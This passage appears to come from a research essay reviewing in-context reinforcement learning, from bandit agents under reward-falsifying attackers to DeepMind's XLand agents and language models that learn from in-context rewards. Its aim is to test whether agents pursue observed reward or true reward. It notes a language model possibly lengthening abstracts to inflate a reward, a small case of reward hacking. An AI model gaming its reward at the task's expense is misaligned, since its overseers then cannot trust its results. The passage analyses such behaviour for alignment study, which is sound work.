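There is evidence of something like this in the linear bandits. When attackers altered 20% of rewards, the retrained agent's average regret was between 1.2 and 2.4, depending on which algorithm the attackers had trained against. With accurate rewards it was 3.89, and no algorithm in the comparison got below 2.94. The agent could hardly have done better with false rewards unless they revealed the best arm, which is plausible because each attacker had learned what to falsify in its own task. The agent was using the corruption to find the best arm, much as the agent of Wang and colleagues used the eleventh arm.

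The idea of a corrected posterior rests on a theorem about an idealised DPT, and Chen and colleagues found that trained models of this type depart from this ideal. Sasnauskas and colleagues also leave open whether their training approaches the equilibrium they assume between agent and attackers. Still, the idea explains why the agent copes with familiar attackers but not with random amounts or a flexible opponent: its expectations about falsification come from the attackers it faced in training.

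This makes the corrected posterior another task prior, over combinations of tasks and attackers. The task-prior explanation therefore accounts for both the original failures and the recovery. The two goal-based explanations are harder to judge. An agent that pursued true reward but had encountered only one kind of attacker would fail in the same cases. After further training, the agent no longer followed the false reward values, but this is weak evidence against pursuit of observed reward because the training penalised following them.

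### What an imitator can reveal

The DPT was trained only to match the oracle, so its results can show how an in-context learner handles false evidence, but not what an agent selected for reward would come to value.

In one experiment, the researchers repeated the further training but replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm. With accurate rewards, the agent's regret rose from 13.0 to 25.9. Copying all of these errors would mean choosing the second-best arm on 30% of pulls, which would add 25 points, so the actual increase was about half that. Slower learning may explain some of it, but training to maximise reward would not have encouraged the agent to copy these mistakes.

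An agent's response to false rewards also depends on which teacher it imitates. Sasnauskas and colleagues used Algorithm Distillation to train a transformer on recordings of Thompson sampling. Under the corruption trained against the DPT, this transformer had a regret of 84.5, closer to Thompson sampling's 97.8 than to the DPT's 59.7. Its weakness to false rewards therefore seems to come partly from its teacher.

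In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach hidden goals while avoiding hidden obstacles. Each agent's input included a budget, the cost it could still incur in the current trial. When the researchers raised the budget at test time, the agent trained by reinforcement took more risks, earned more reward and nearly always stayed within the budget. An agent trained on recordings of a safe RL algorithm did not respond consistently, and in the grid version of the task its reward tended to fall as the budget rose.

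The budgets also varied in training and the number was always accurate, so this was not a test of altered reward. The imitating agent also received a target for its reward, which makes the comparison less controlled. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an RL² agent would respond to false rewards as the DPT did.

### The missing test on agents trained by reinforcement

A search of research papers found none that directly ran Hubinger's side-channel test. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, described the test as a proposal and noted that few such experiments exist. Researchers have altered the rewards that language models see in context, with conflicting results. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards hardly affected improvement, while *Reward Is Enough* reports worse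 performance without them.

The closest experiment on an agent with fixed weights that was trained by reinforcement is a simulation of dopamine in the brain. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) argue that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex much as the outer loop trains an RL² network. Neuroscientists commonly interpret brief changes in dopamine as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. When the simulated network received this error as an input in place of the reward, it behaved much as before on the paper's other tasks.

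The researchers then simulated an experiment in which rats chose between two levers. One always gave a small reward, and the other sometimes gave a large one. Blocking the rats' dopamine when a lever gave a reward made them choose that lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave none made them choose it more. In the simulation, the researchers lowered or raised the network's input at the corresponding moments, and its preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats'. Since the network's weights were fixed, the altered signal must have worked through its memory.

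This shows that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will follow a falsified reward signal, at least in a task with two levers. It doesn't show why, because the altered input had replaced the reward, leaving the network little other information to use, and all three explanations predict the same shift.

The 2018 paper also points out that a network like this could use any signal that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice, instead of a reward number. If a network received both the taste and the number, an experimenter could run a test like the one with the lamp in the maze by falsifying only the number.

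Researchers can train a second agent without the reward input to learn how useful the input is for acquiring the skill. To learn what an agent trained with the reward does when it disappears, they have to remove it after training. The 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues doesn't make clear whether they retrained the network when they withheld the reward.

*Vintix* (2025) uses Algorithm Distillation to train an agent to control simulated robots. A version trained without rewards improved more slowly and reached a lower level on Meta-World, a set of robot tasks. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) instead sets every reward in an already trained transformer's context to 0 and reports the effect on the network's internal map of its surroundings. When rewards are present, they sometimes push the rewarded location further from the others on this map. This is evidence that rewards shape the map, but it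 doesn't show how the agent would act without them.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes in-context transformer agents that never receive a numerical reward. In both training and testing, they learn only from preferences, such as which of two options is better. They performed about as well as reward-trained agents on bandits, navigation and continuous control. They could serve as a comparison in a side-channel test. If reversed preferences misled them as badly as inverted rewards misled a reward-trained agent, the reward-trained agent's failure would not be evidence that it valued the number.

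## Large agents trained in generated worlds

Testing whether an agent trusts its reward input requires an agent that has other evidence of success, like the lamp in the maze. DeepMind has built two large agents of this kind. Each receives a description of its goal and a view of its surroundings, so it can often see whether it has succeeded. Both learned in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with a program that generates tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand and the first agent. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second, AdA, short for "Adaptive Agent". Hoppmann and Scholz present AdA as the end of a line of work that began with MAML and RL².

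### Goals and rules in XLand

An XLand task consists of a world, a game and, in many cases, other players. The world is a landscape of floors at different heights, usually with ramps between them, and contains black, purple and yellow objects such as cubes and spheres. The game gives each player a goal made up of simple statements about the scene, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". The player earns 1 point for every time step at which its goal is true. In the 2021 version, a goal could offer several options, each with several statements that had to be true together. The reward in state $s$ is then

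$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only if every statement in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete.

Reward depends only on the goal and the current scene, so a player that knows its goal and can see enough of the scene can tell whether it is earning reward without being given the reward value.

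AdA's goals are simpler, with one statement each, but its worlds have hidden production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. To create a task, the program picks a goal and builds a chain of one to four rules that leads to the objects the goal requires. It then adds irrelevant objects and dead-end rules, which can use up something the player needs. Finally, it hides a random part of this information, which can be a whole rule, one kind of object, or the relation that triggers a rule. The player has to experiment to find out what is missing, as in Alchemy, the potion game that inspired these rules.

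### What each agent receives

The 2021 agent chooses its actions from a camera image, the forces on any object it is holding, and its encoded goal. It never receives reward as an input. Stooke and colleagues gave the previous reward only to the value function, or critic, because this made learning faster. After training, the value function does not affect the agent's actions.

AdA also receives an image, a goal, the visible rules, its last action, the time left and its last reward. The reward appears in three input fields, two of them left over from the 2021 format, so an experimenter who wanted to alter the reward signal would have to change all three.

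| | 2021 agent | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded goal | Yes | Yes |
| Camera image | Yes | Yes |
| Last reward | No | Yes |
| Hidden rules to discover | No | In many tasks |
| Attempts at each task in training | One, lasting two minutes | One to six, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each |

We can't learn anything about the 2021 agent by changing the reward value at test time, because its policy would receive the same inputs. The agent resembles the comparison agent in Hubinger's proposal that never receives its reward, except that it reads at least part of its goal from an input.

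An experimenter could give AdA a false reward number while keeping the goal and the image accurate. The goal and the image would then serve the same purpose as the lamp, and the agent would have to rely on either them or the reward number.

### Held-out tasks and tasks outside the generator

Both teams tested their agents on tasks kept out of training. Stooke and colleagues combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of co-players. They excluded any game from training if it matched a test game, even if it matched only after swapping the colours of objects. Bauer and colleagues used 1,000 test tasks and also kept their games out of training.

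Blocked tasks have a training probability of zero, so they meet Xiong and colleagues' formal definition of an out-of-distribution task. But the blocked games differ from the training games no more than the training games differ from one another. High scores on them rule out simple memorisation, but give little evidence of what an agent does when a regularity of the generator no longer holds.

Other tests put the agents in situations that the generator could not produce. In the 2021 version, every training world had a route to its higher floors and no inescapable pits, so the generator could not produce a world without ramps or with such a pit. AdA never trained on episodes with more than six trials. Many of the hand-written tasks describe situations that were rare but not absent in training, but one of AdA's tasks needs a chain of seven rules, and the generator's chains had at most four.

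The 2021 agent did well on the blocked games. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by the best score that a mixture of trained agents could achieve with the same goal. The final agent's median was 112% on this scale, and its tenth percentile was 82%. It earned at least one point in 95% of test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a human player. However, an agent can earn one point by satisfying its goal for only one of 900 time steps.

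The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points on these out of a maximum of 900, which no player could quite reach because getting to the objects takes time. On a selection of these tasks, it reached only 39% of the maximum. After 30 minutes of further training on each, it reached 77%, compared with 9% for an agent trained from scratch for the same time. The agent's earlier training was therefore useful for many tasks on which it did poorly with fixed weights.

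Bauer and colleagues tested whether a wider range of training tasks helps AdA by comparing agents trained on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on test tasks, especially those where the agents did worst, and the larger of two networks benefited more. But each agent's test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks, so this result doesn't establish that a wider range helps on tasks from outside that generator.

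Experimenters also have a hard time working out what either agent should expect of a new task. They can determine a bandit agent's prior from its training distribution, but neither XLand agent trained on the generator's raw output. For the 2021 agent, a filter selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it at that point, and the filter's thresholds also changed during training. AdA repeatedly trained on tasks where its predictions of future reward were least accurate in the last trial. The mix of tasks therefore depended on each agent's progress, and experimenters can't tell from the generator's settings how often the agent met a given kind of task.

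### Recognising success without a reward number

One of the 2021 tasks puts the agent in an open room with three cubes. The agent earns points while the black and yellow cubes are both near the purple cube but not near each other, as when the purple cube is in the middle of a row. For dozens of seconds, the agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and moved them again. It stopped when it happened on an arrangement that satisfied the goal, without a reward number as a cue to stop.

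The researchers chose this one example to illustrate the behaviour, but they also examined the agent's internal states in 30,000 episodes. They grouped similar states and guessed, from the group alone, whether the agent was earning a point at that moment. The guesses passed their threshold of 80% accuracy, weighting rewarded and unrewarded states equally. The network therefore carries information about whether the agent has succeeded.

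Stooke and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent can reason from its image about how objects relate to the goal. That seems right, but training directly encouraged this ability in two ways. One part of the network was trained to predict which of the goal's statements were true. A penalty also pushed the policy network's estimate of future reward towards the value function's estimate. Unlike the policy network, the value function received the last reward, so the policy network had an incentive to infer that reward from the image.

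The agent could therefore be pursuing something like reward without receiving reward as an input. To give it false evidence, an experimenter would have to change the image, for example by making a purple cube look yellow. That test would have the same weakness as inverting a bandit's rewards, because the image is the agent's only evidence about the scene.

### Habits that usually work

In the task Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. The agent earns points while it is not holding the sphere and the sphere is not touching the floor at the bottom. An earlier version of the 2021 agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning points briefly as it fell. The final version threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body. It often trapped the sphere against a wall and then stood still, earning points until the end of the episode.

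Both versions earned true reward, so neither was obviously pursuing a wrong goal. The earlier version might have habitually picked up whatever the goal mentioned, and let go of the sphere because holding it earned nothing. That habit explains the final version less well, since the final version stopped handling the sphere once it was safe.

A game based on rock, paper, scissors gives better evidence of habit. A player earns points for holding a sphere unless the opponent holds one of the same colour or the colour that beats it. Yellow beats black, black beats purple, and purple beats yellow. In the test, the opponent always tries to hold the yellow sphere, so the obvious reply is to pick up the purple one.

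The earlier version picked a sphere at random and earned nothing when it chose black. The final version noticed that the opponent had the yellow sphere and stole it. Yellow earns points once the opponent no longer has it, but the agent then has to keep it from an opponent trying to take it back. Neither version looked for the purple sphere. Stooke and colleagues observed elsewhere that the agent would tag another player who was holding an object relevant to its goal, whatever that player intended. Taking things from opponents seems to be a general habit that worked well across many games, and the agent used it here although a better option was available.

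The clearest sign of a task prior comes from a world outside the generator. The agent has to reach an object on the far side of a chasm, which it could do by building a ramp across. Instead it falls in and can't get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that their agents assume they cannot get trapped, and no training world contradicted this. A sensible agent with that prior would make this sort of mistake. The agent gets only one attempt, so the test can't show whether it would learn from the fall.

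In another world outside the generator, the agent has to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. In the published example, it threw objects about until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent tool use might come from a habit of disturbing things when the agent doesn't know what to do. The agent also failed when a task required several ramps, as one would expect if its single ramp was partly luck.

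### Changing the goal partway through

Experimenters can alter the 2021 agent's goal input, but not its reward input. Stooke and colleagues did this in 500 test tasks with simple goals and an inactive co-player. They gave the agent one goal, replaced it with another a third of the way through a longer episode, and scored the agent only on the second. The goal had never changed during an episode in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as it did when the researchers cleared its memory as the goal changed.

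The agent doesn't keep pursuing its original goal after the goal changes. The network's design may explain much of this, because its recurrent memory stores the agent's observations without reference to the goal. A later part of the network then uses the goal to select the relevant parts of that memory. An agent whose memory mixed observations with the goal might have had more trouble adapting to the change.

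The researchers also changed the scoring to match the new goal, so the goal input stayed accurate. If they had changed the input but kept scoring the original goal, the agent would almost certainly have pursued the new goal and earned little reward. This would reveal little about what the agent values, as with a bandit agent that follows altered rewards.

### AdA's hidden rules and probe tasks

In one of AdA's probe tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. Under two hidden rules, one combination of objects creates the cube and another destroys objects the agent needs. With one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and either creates the cube or destroys the objects it needs. In later trials it gathers the right objects more quickly. By the eighth trial, it scores almost as well as a version of AdA that had further training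 on the probe tasks.

Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 such tasks for a single player. Four have the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, but the rules differ. Since AdA's weights are fixed and its starting view is the same in all four, only experience within the episode can lead it to act differently in each. Two other tasks resemble bandits. In one, the object the agent needs is behind one of two doors at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one door per trial.

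AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the 1,000 generated test tasks. The gain was largest between one trial and two. Its first-trial scores matched those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

The researchers also had 100 people play the 30 probe tasks, after 23 practice tasks. The median scores of people and AdA both rose with the number of trials, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, although some players reported lag. AdA solved one difficult construction task when its rules were visible, but people did not, probably because the task requires very precise control.

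Human players solved Spacer Tool, but AdA did not. The player has to bring two objects together, but either object vanishes if the player lifts or touches it. The solution is to push them together with a third object, which is extremely rarely the solution to a task in XLand. The version of AdA with further training on the probe tasks also failed, so a habit of lifting objects, held in fixed weights, can't be the whole explanation. An agent earns no points on a task like this until it succeeds, so more training may give it nothing to learn from.

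A task called Push, Don't Lift is a better test of the lifting habit. Most training tasks require lifting, but here hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so it has to push cubes with its body. An agent that kept lifting cubes after several trials would be acting as if it were still in an ordinary training task. If it stopped lifting but then wandered about, it would have noticed the rule without working out that it had to push. Bauer and colleagues plot AdA's score on this task but don't describe how the agent behaved.

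Two other tasks start with the goal already met. In one, touching either object destroys it and ends the reward, so the best policy is to do nothing. In the other, looking at an object destroys it, so the agent should look at the sky. An agent that habitually fetches or inspects objects would lose reward in these tasks. It could learn to stop either from the drop in reward or from the goal and what it saw happen, so success wouldn't show which it used.

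### Where the adaptation ends

When AdA was trained on episodes of at most six trials, its scores stopped improving after 13 trials. It may have had nothing left to learn, or earlier trials may have dropped out of its memory. The usual memory covers about 1,800 time steps, enough for only six of the longest trials.

Bauer and colleagues tested both possibilities with a smaller version of the agent. Training on episodes of up to 24 trials considerably raised the scores in later trials, even without a longer memory, and raised them further with a memory four times as long. A longer memory alone made no difference. The limit therefore came mainly from training, in which the agent had never experienced a long episode and so had not learned to use one.

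The agent stops updating because the episode has gone on longer than any in training, even if the task is ordinary. This failure has little to do with goals or with expectations about hidden rules. An experimenter who altered AdA's rewards only in the twentieth trial might see no response and wrongly conclude that the agent was resisting the change.

AdA also shows no sign of using the number of trials left, although it receives this number as an input. Its first-trial scores were nearly the same whether an episode had one trial or eight. A Bayes-optimal agent would sometimes give up points early to gain information for later, as the bandit agent did when it pulled the eleventh arm. Bauer and colleagues note that exploring more might never be worthwhile in their tasks. They also think training may have discouraged it, because the agent learned from the points in every trial and discounted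 later points.

### What demonstrations could repair

A demonstration can help distinguish a wrong expectation from a missing skill. If an agent fails only because it expects the wrong rule, watching a successful attempt should correct that expectation. In one set of experiments, a version of AdA fine-tuned on the probe tasks controlled the agent's body in the first trial, while the original AdA received its usual inputs. The original AdA, which had never trained with such demonstrations, then took over.

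AdA's median score across the probe tasks was higher with a demonstration than without, for every number of trials, although it couldn't copy its teacher exactly. Demonstrations worked best for short routes and for solutions with one or two rules. In a task that required matching two colours, AdA normally tried several objects to find the right rule, but after a demonstration it triggered that rule at once and got a perfect score. With three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. On one long route, the demonstration probably didn't fit in its memory.

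In one pair of tasks, AdA showed a habit that a demonstration could overcome. Both tasks use the same world, but the agent has to find a black cube on the left in one and a yellow cube on the right in the other. The agent can see the cube from its starting point but not from where the path divides. With few trials, AdA scored lower on the yellow cube task, and in a published example it went to the black cube even though its goal input specified the yellow one. After a demonstration by a person or the trained teacher, it went to the yellow cube.

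Bauer and colleagues suggest that AdA had acquired a preference either for black cubes or for going left. Their tasks can't distinguish the two because colour and side always changed together. Putting the black cube on the right would show which it was. Either way, the preference was weak enough for one successful trial to override, which suggests that AdA's prior over tasks still responds to evidence.

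Bauer and colleagues tried human demonstrations on six tasks, including Spacer Tool and another task in which lifting or touching the objects destroys them. AdA still failed at both. No human demonstration enabled it to do anything it couldn't already do, and the researchers suspect that these tasks were too far from its training. The demonstration had included a solution and the points it earned, so not knowing the rules can't fully explain the failure. AdA may have been unable to store this kind of solution in its memory or turn it into actions.

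### Setting the goal against the reward

Neither XLand paper reports a test in which the goal conflicted with the reward, even in the appendices. Bauer and colleagues also don't report training AdA without its reward input, so it isn't clear how much AdA relies on that input. The 2021 agent recognised success without it, and AdA might have learned to do the same. However, some of AdA's goals depend on things it can't see all at once, such as whether any black sphere has a clear line of sight to a yellow one. The reward would be especially useful for those goals, so AdA has probably learned to use it at least some of the time.

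An experimenter could create a conflict by falsifying either input. Suppose the experimenter scores AdA for holding a black cube in a world that also contains a purple pyramid.

| Test | If AdA goes by its goal input | If AdA goes by its reward input |
|---|---|---|
| The goal names the cube, but the reward input shows 1 only while AdA holds the pyramid | Holds the cube and earns true reward | Holds the pyramid and earns nothing |
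| The goal names the pyramid, but the reward input shows 1 only while AdA holds the cube | Holds the pyramid and earns nothing | Holds the cube and earns true reward |

For AdA, the two tests would differ only in the choice of object. In each, its two inputs point to different objects, and nothing indicates which input is false. An agent that always followed its goal would seem to pursue true reward in the first test and ignore it in the second. The experimenter therefore needs both tests and, as with the lamp, still learns only which input AdA follows.

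The agent receives its goal from the first step, but its reward input stays at 0 until something changes it. An agent that valued only the reward input would still begin by looking for the object in its goal, because that had always been the way to get a 1. It could not show this preference until it had picked up the pyramid, so the experimenter should make the pyramid easy to pick up by accident and allow several trials afterwards. The test should also stay within the number of trials over which AdA is known to adapt.

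If AdA then switched from the cube to the pyramid, knowing from earlier trials how each affected the reward input, it would nearly meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, unless it took the reward input as better evidence of the real task than the goal input. If it stayed with the cube, it might value the goal, or it might follow the goal input out of habit and pay little attention to the reward.

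Turner's argument about model-free training doesn't directly apply to AdA, whose training algorithm also teaches the network to predict its rewards up to four steps ahead. An experimenter could examine these predictions while AdA held the cube and saw a 0, to see whether it expected the next reward to follow the goal or the recent numbers. AdA doesn't necessarily choose actions by comparing these predictions, and its actions might not agree with them, just as the CoinRun agent ran through the wall that its critic valued most.

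## Language models that learn from reward in context

A language model receives its instructions, past attempts and any rewards as text in a single context. If a user scores its poem 3 out of 10 and asks for another, the second poem may be better even though the weights haven't changed. This inner loop works much as it does in AdA. The outer loop begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Each document is a little like a separate task, because the network has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is, as Ortega and colleagues' network inferred a coin's bias from its tosses. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding.

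Nobody can infer a language model's task prior from its training data, because the data include much of the internet. Out-of-distribution tasks are also hard to identify, since a household chore absent from the reinforcement learning stage may appear on thousands of web pages. A model may know enough about a task to do it well without any reward, in which case altering the reward reveals little.

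### Training across several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) presents LaMer, which applies the idea behind RL² to a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model gets up to three trials at the same task, and the episode ends at the first success. After a failed trial, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next trial, and both stay in its context.

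Training credits each action with the reward that follows it in the same trial, plus a discounted share of the reward from later trials:

$$G^{(n)}_t = g^{(n)}_t + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}_0$$

Here $g^{(n)}_t$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of trial $n$, $g^{(m)}_0$ is the total reward of a later trial $m$, and $\gamma$ is normally 0.6. Suppose the first trial fails and the second earns 1 point. Ignoring discounting within trials, every action in the failed trial gets a credit of 0.6, so training can reinforce actions in a failed trial that the model learned something from.

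The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the standard RL methods in the paper. Both methods use the same algorithm to adjust the model's weights and the same number of attempts per update. In Sokoban the model pushes boxes onto targets, in Minesweeper it avoids hidden mines, and in Webshop it looks for a product that matches a request. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three trials.

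| Task | Training | One trial | Two trials | Three trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Standard | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Standard | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Standard | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse on the first trial and much better afterwards, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early reward for information. AdA did not show this pattern. Standard training also made the model's attempts more alike, which helps explain why it gained so little from extra trials. But in Sokoban, the player can see everything, so LaMer's gains there can't come from uncovering hidden facts. It may have become better at abandoning a plan that didn't work.

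LaMer is poorly suited to tests with altered rewards. Because an episode ends at the first success, the earlier trials in its context are all failures, and it has to learn mainly from what happened in them. Labeling a failed trial as a success would create a history that never occurred in training.

Both methods did worse on boards with more boxes or mines than in training, but LaMer still led by 10 percentage points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest Minesweeper boards. The paper also tests unseen types of task in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The models trained on four kinds of chore, and the test added two more: cooling an object and putting it somewhere, and moving two objects. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for standard training.

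These results are good evidence that the skill transfers, but not that LaMer is especially suited to unfamiliar tasks. Its 23-point lead on cooling was about the same as its lead on cleaning, which was a training task. With prompting alone, the original model completed 42.8% of the cooling tasks and 21.2% of the two-object tasks, so pretraining had supplied part of what these "unseen" tasks required.

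LaMer's training takes two to three times as long, because each trial has to wait for the one before it.

### A habit that ignores the context

LaMer has a model repeat one task until it succeeds. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models on a series of different tasks in the same environment. After each task, the model receives a prompt that includes its reward and writes hints for itself, which go into the context for the next task.

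In one type of environment, the model must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Its four actions have meaningless names, and the direction each name stands for changes from one environment to the next. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on the first map from 18% to 45%. A model that doesn't yet know its controls can't do much better than 45%, since one wrong step may end the game. On the fourth map, where the model could use its own hints, training raised the success rate from 28% to 76%.

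This kind of learning doesn't always require showing the model its reward. In another environment, a larger model had to find the equation that governs a physical system. The reward measured how close its equation was to the true one, but was never shown to the model. The model still learned to do better on later tasks in a series, using the measurements it had collected.

Training on the lake also improved the smaller model's scores in a simulated computer terminal. But the model did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones, so the improvement didn't come from carrying lessons between tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model didn't carry lessons over because the terminal tasks in a series were mostly unrelated.

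Training can also teach a model to disregard its context. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-armed bandit whose payouts are visible before the agent chooses. In context 1, arm 1 pays 0.6 and arm 2 pays 0.4. In context 2, the payouts are reversed. A share $\rho$ of the training episodes use context 1. The agent has nothing to explore and needs no prior, because it can always take the arm with the larger number. Its policy is

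$$P(\text{arm 1}) = \sigma\left(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2\right)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the visible payouts and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ make the choice depend on the payouts. The biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ favour an arm whatever the payouts are. All four start at zero.

Suppose $\rho = 0.8$. By their equations, at the start of training $w_1$ changes at a rate of 0.02, $w_2$ at −0.01, $b_1$ at 0.03 and $b_2$ at −0.03. The sum inside $\sigma$ then rises at a rate of 0.076 in context 1 and 0.074 in context 2, so the agent learns to prefer arm 1 almost equally in both, although arm 1 is the worse arm in context 2. If the contexts are equally common, the biases stay at zero and the weights grow together. The sum then rises at 0.001 in context 1 and falls at 0.001 in context 2, so the agent learns the correct preference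 in each, but more than 70 times more slowly. The payouts differ by only 0.2, so the weights have to grow a lot before they affect the choice. By the same equations, once context 1 makes up more than 50.4% of episodes, training initially makes the agent worse in context 2.

With unlimited training and unlimited weights, the agent learns to choose correctly in both contexts. But in a simulation with $\rho = 0.8$, it still favoured arm 1 in both after 800,000 updates. Chen and colleagues then added a penalty on large weights as a stand-in for limited capacity. Agents that had one context in 70% or more of their training episodes strongly favoured a single arm in both contexts, while a 60–40 split did little harm. The agent with balanced training picked the better arm about 93% of the time in either context.

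This habit differs from the one in the two-task bandit, where an agent trained mostly on task L stayed on arm 1 because that was its best choice. In a 70–30 mixture, always choosing arm 1 earns this agent an average of 0.54, while choosing according to the payouts it sees would earn 0.6. The agent earns less than it could even on its own training distribution, so the habit is a failure of training rather than a rational prior. If an experimenter falsified the payouts, the agent would hardly respond, and the experimenter might mistake this for resistance to false information.

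The analysis covers a policy with four parameters. A pretrained language model can already compare 0.6 with 0.4, and might learn to use the context much sooner than this policy. Still, the frozen lake environments avoid the problem by shuffling the controls, so that no single action name is right most of the time.

### Changing the rewards in a prompt

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B a long series of customers' questions to a bank. Each question belongs to one of 77 categories, such as "declined transfer". The model names a category and receives feedback in words on whether it was right, but it isn't given the correct category after a mistake. A second dataset has 150 categories of requests to a general assistant.

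In the most stable version of the method, each prompt contains a random tenth of the stored answers with their feedback. The table shows the model's accuracy (%) on separate test questions after 10,000 questions.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | 77 banking categories | 150 general categories |
|---|---|---|
| None, before any learning | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Only correct answers, marked as correct | 66.0 | 81.4 |
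| All answers, accurate feedback | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| All answers, 10% of feedback inverted | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| All answers, no feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All answers, all feedback inverted | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Only wrong answers, marked as wrong | 21.4 | 20.8 |

Monea and colleagues conclude that gains are negligible when feedback is removed or inverted. This is true when the prompt contains the full record of past answers, but in that version the model learned little even from accurate feedback. The conclusion doesn't fit the table, where accuracy still rose by 11 to 20 points.

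The model improved even when its feedback was inverted, and on the general requests it did better with inverted feedback than with none. If it had treated the feedback as correct, it would have repeated its wrong answers and avoided its right ones, and its accuracy should have fallen below where it started. An RL² bandit agent would have followed the false rewards to the worse arm.

The category names are probably the reason. Anyone who reads "It declined my transfer" can guess that "declined transfer" is the right category, whatever the feedback. The names give the model evidence about the true reward that doesn't come from the observed reward, as the lamp did in the maze. Past answers can also show the model which categories exist. The model could therefore get this result by matching words, a habit from pretraining, without recognising that the feedback was false or caring about being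 right.

Monea and colleagues also replaced the names with meaningless numbered labels. With only correct answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the general requests rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. Without feedback, it did not improve. Inverting the feedback on these labels would test much better whether the model follows rewards, because the names could no longer help it.

The model learned best when the researchers removed its mistakes, leaving only correct examples, which a model can learn from by imitation without pursuing reward. Including the mistakes lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 45.8%. A mistake teaches less than a correct answer because it rules out only one of 77 categories, but that can't explain the drop, since a good learner could have ignored the mistakes. The model may have been copying its own wrong answers despite the feedback. Monea and colleagues suggest that models learn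 from mistakes only if they reason about them explicitly, which this model had no opportunity to do.

Numerical rewards seem to work better when the model can write out its reasoning. In *Reward Is Enough*, GPT-4.1 has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. After each attempt, the attempt and its rewards are added to the prompt, with an instruction either to try something different or to aim for a higher reward. Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90% of the problems. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though a checker that knew the rules picked the best one.

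The rewards in the game came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated each step by how likely it was to lead to 24. Only the experimenters knew whether the final answer was correct. The observed reward was therefore separate from the true reward from the start, although the two usually agreed. The paper shows the effect of setting every reward to 0 only as curves, which are lower than those for the full method.

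A second test makes it harder for the model to rely on its training data. GPT-4.1 mini received only the titles of 30 papers published after that data ended, and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. Over 200 attempts, the reward rose to 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, so the rewards must have guided the search. But this reward doesn't penalise extra words, so the model could have raised it partly by writing longer abstracts. That would be a small example of increasing the observed reward at the expense of the task.

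*Reward Is Enough* also randomised rewards, but only to study what happens inside Qwen3-32B. The researchers randomly labelled each of five earlier pieces of writing with a 1 or a 10 and measured the network's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly it draws on each part of its input. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to a piece varied with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 348 attended more to low-reward pieces and 249 to high-reward ones. Because the labels were random, the differences were a response to the numbers and not to the quality of the writing. The experiment didn't measure whether this changed what the model wrote next.

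Studies that alter rewards in prompts probably get different results because models can judge their own attempts better on some tasks than on others. When a model can judge its attempts, what it learned in pretraining works against a false reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

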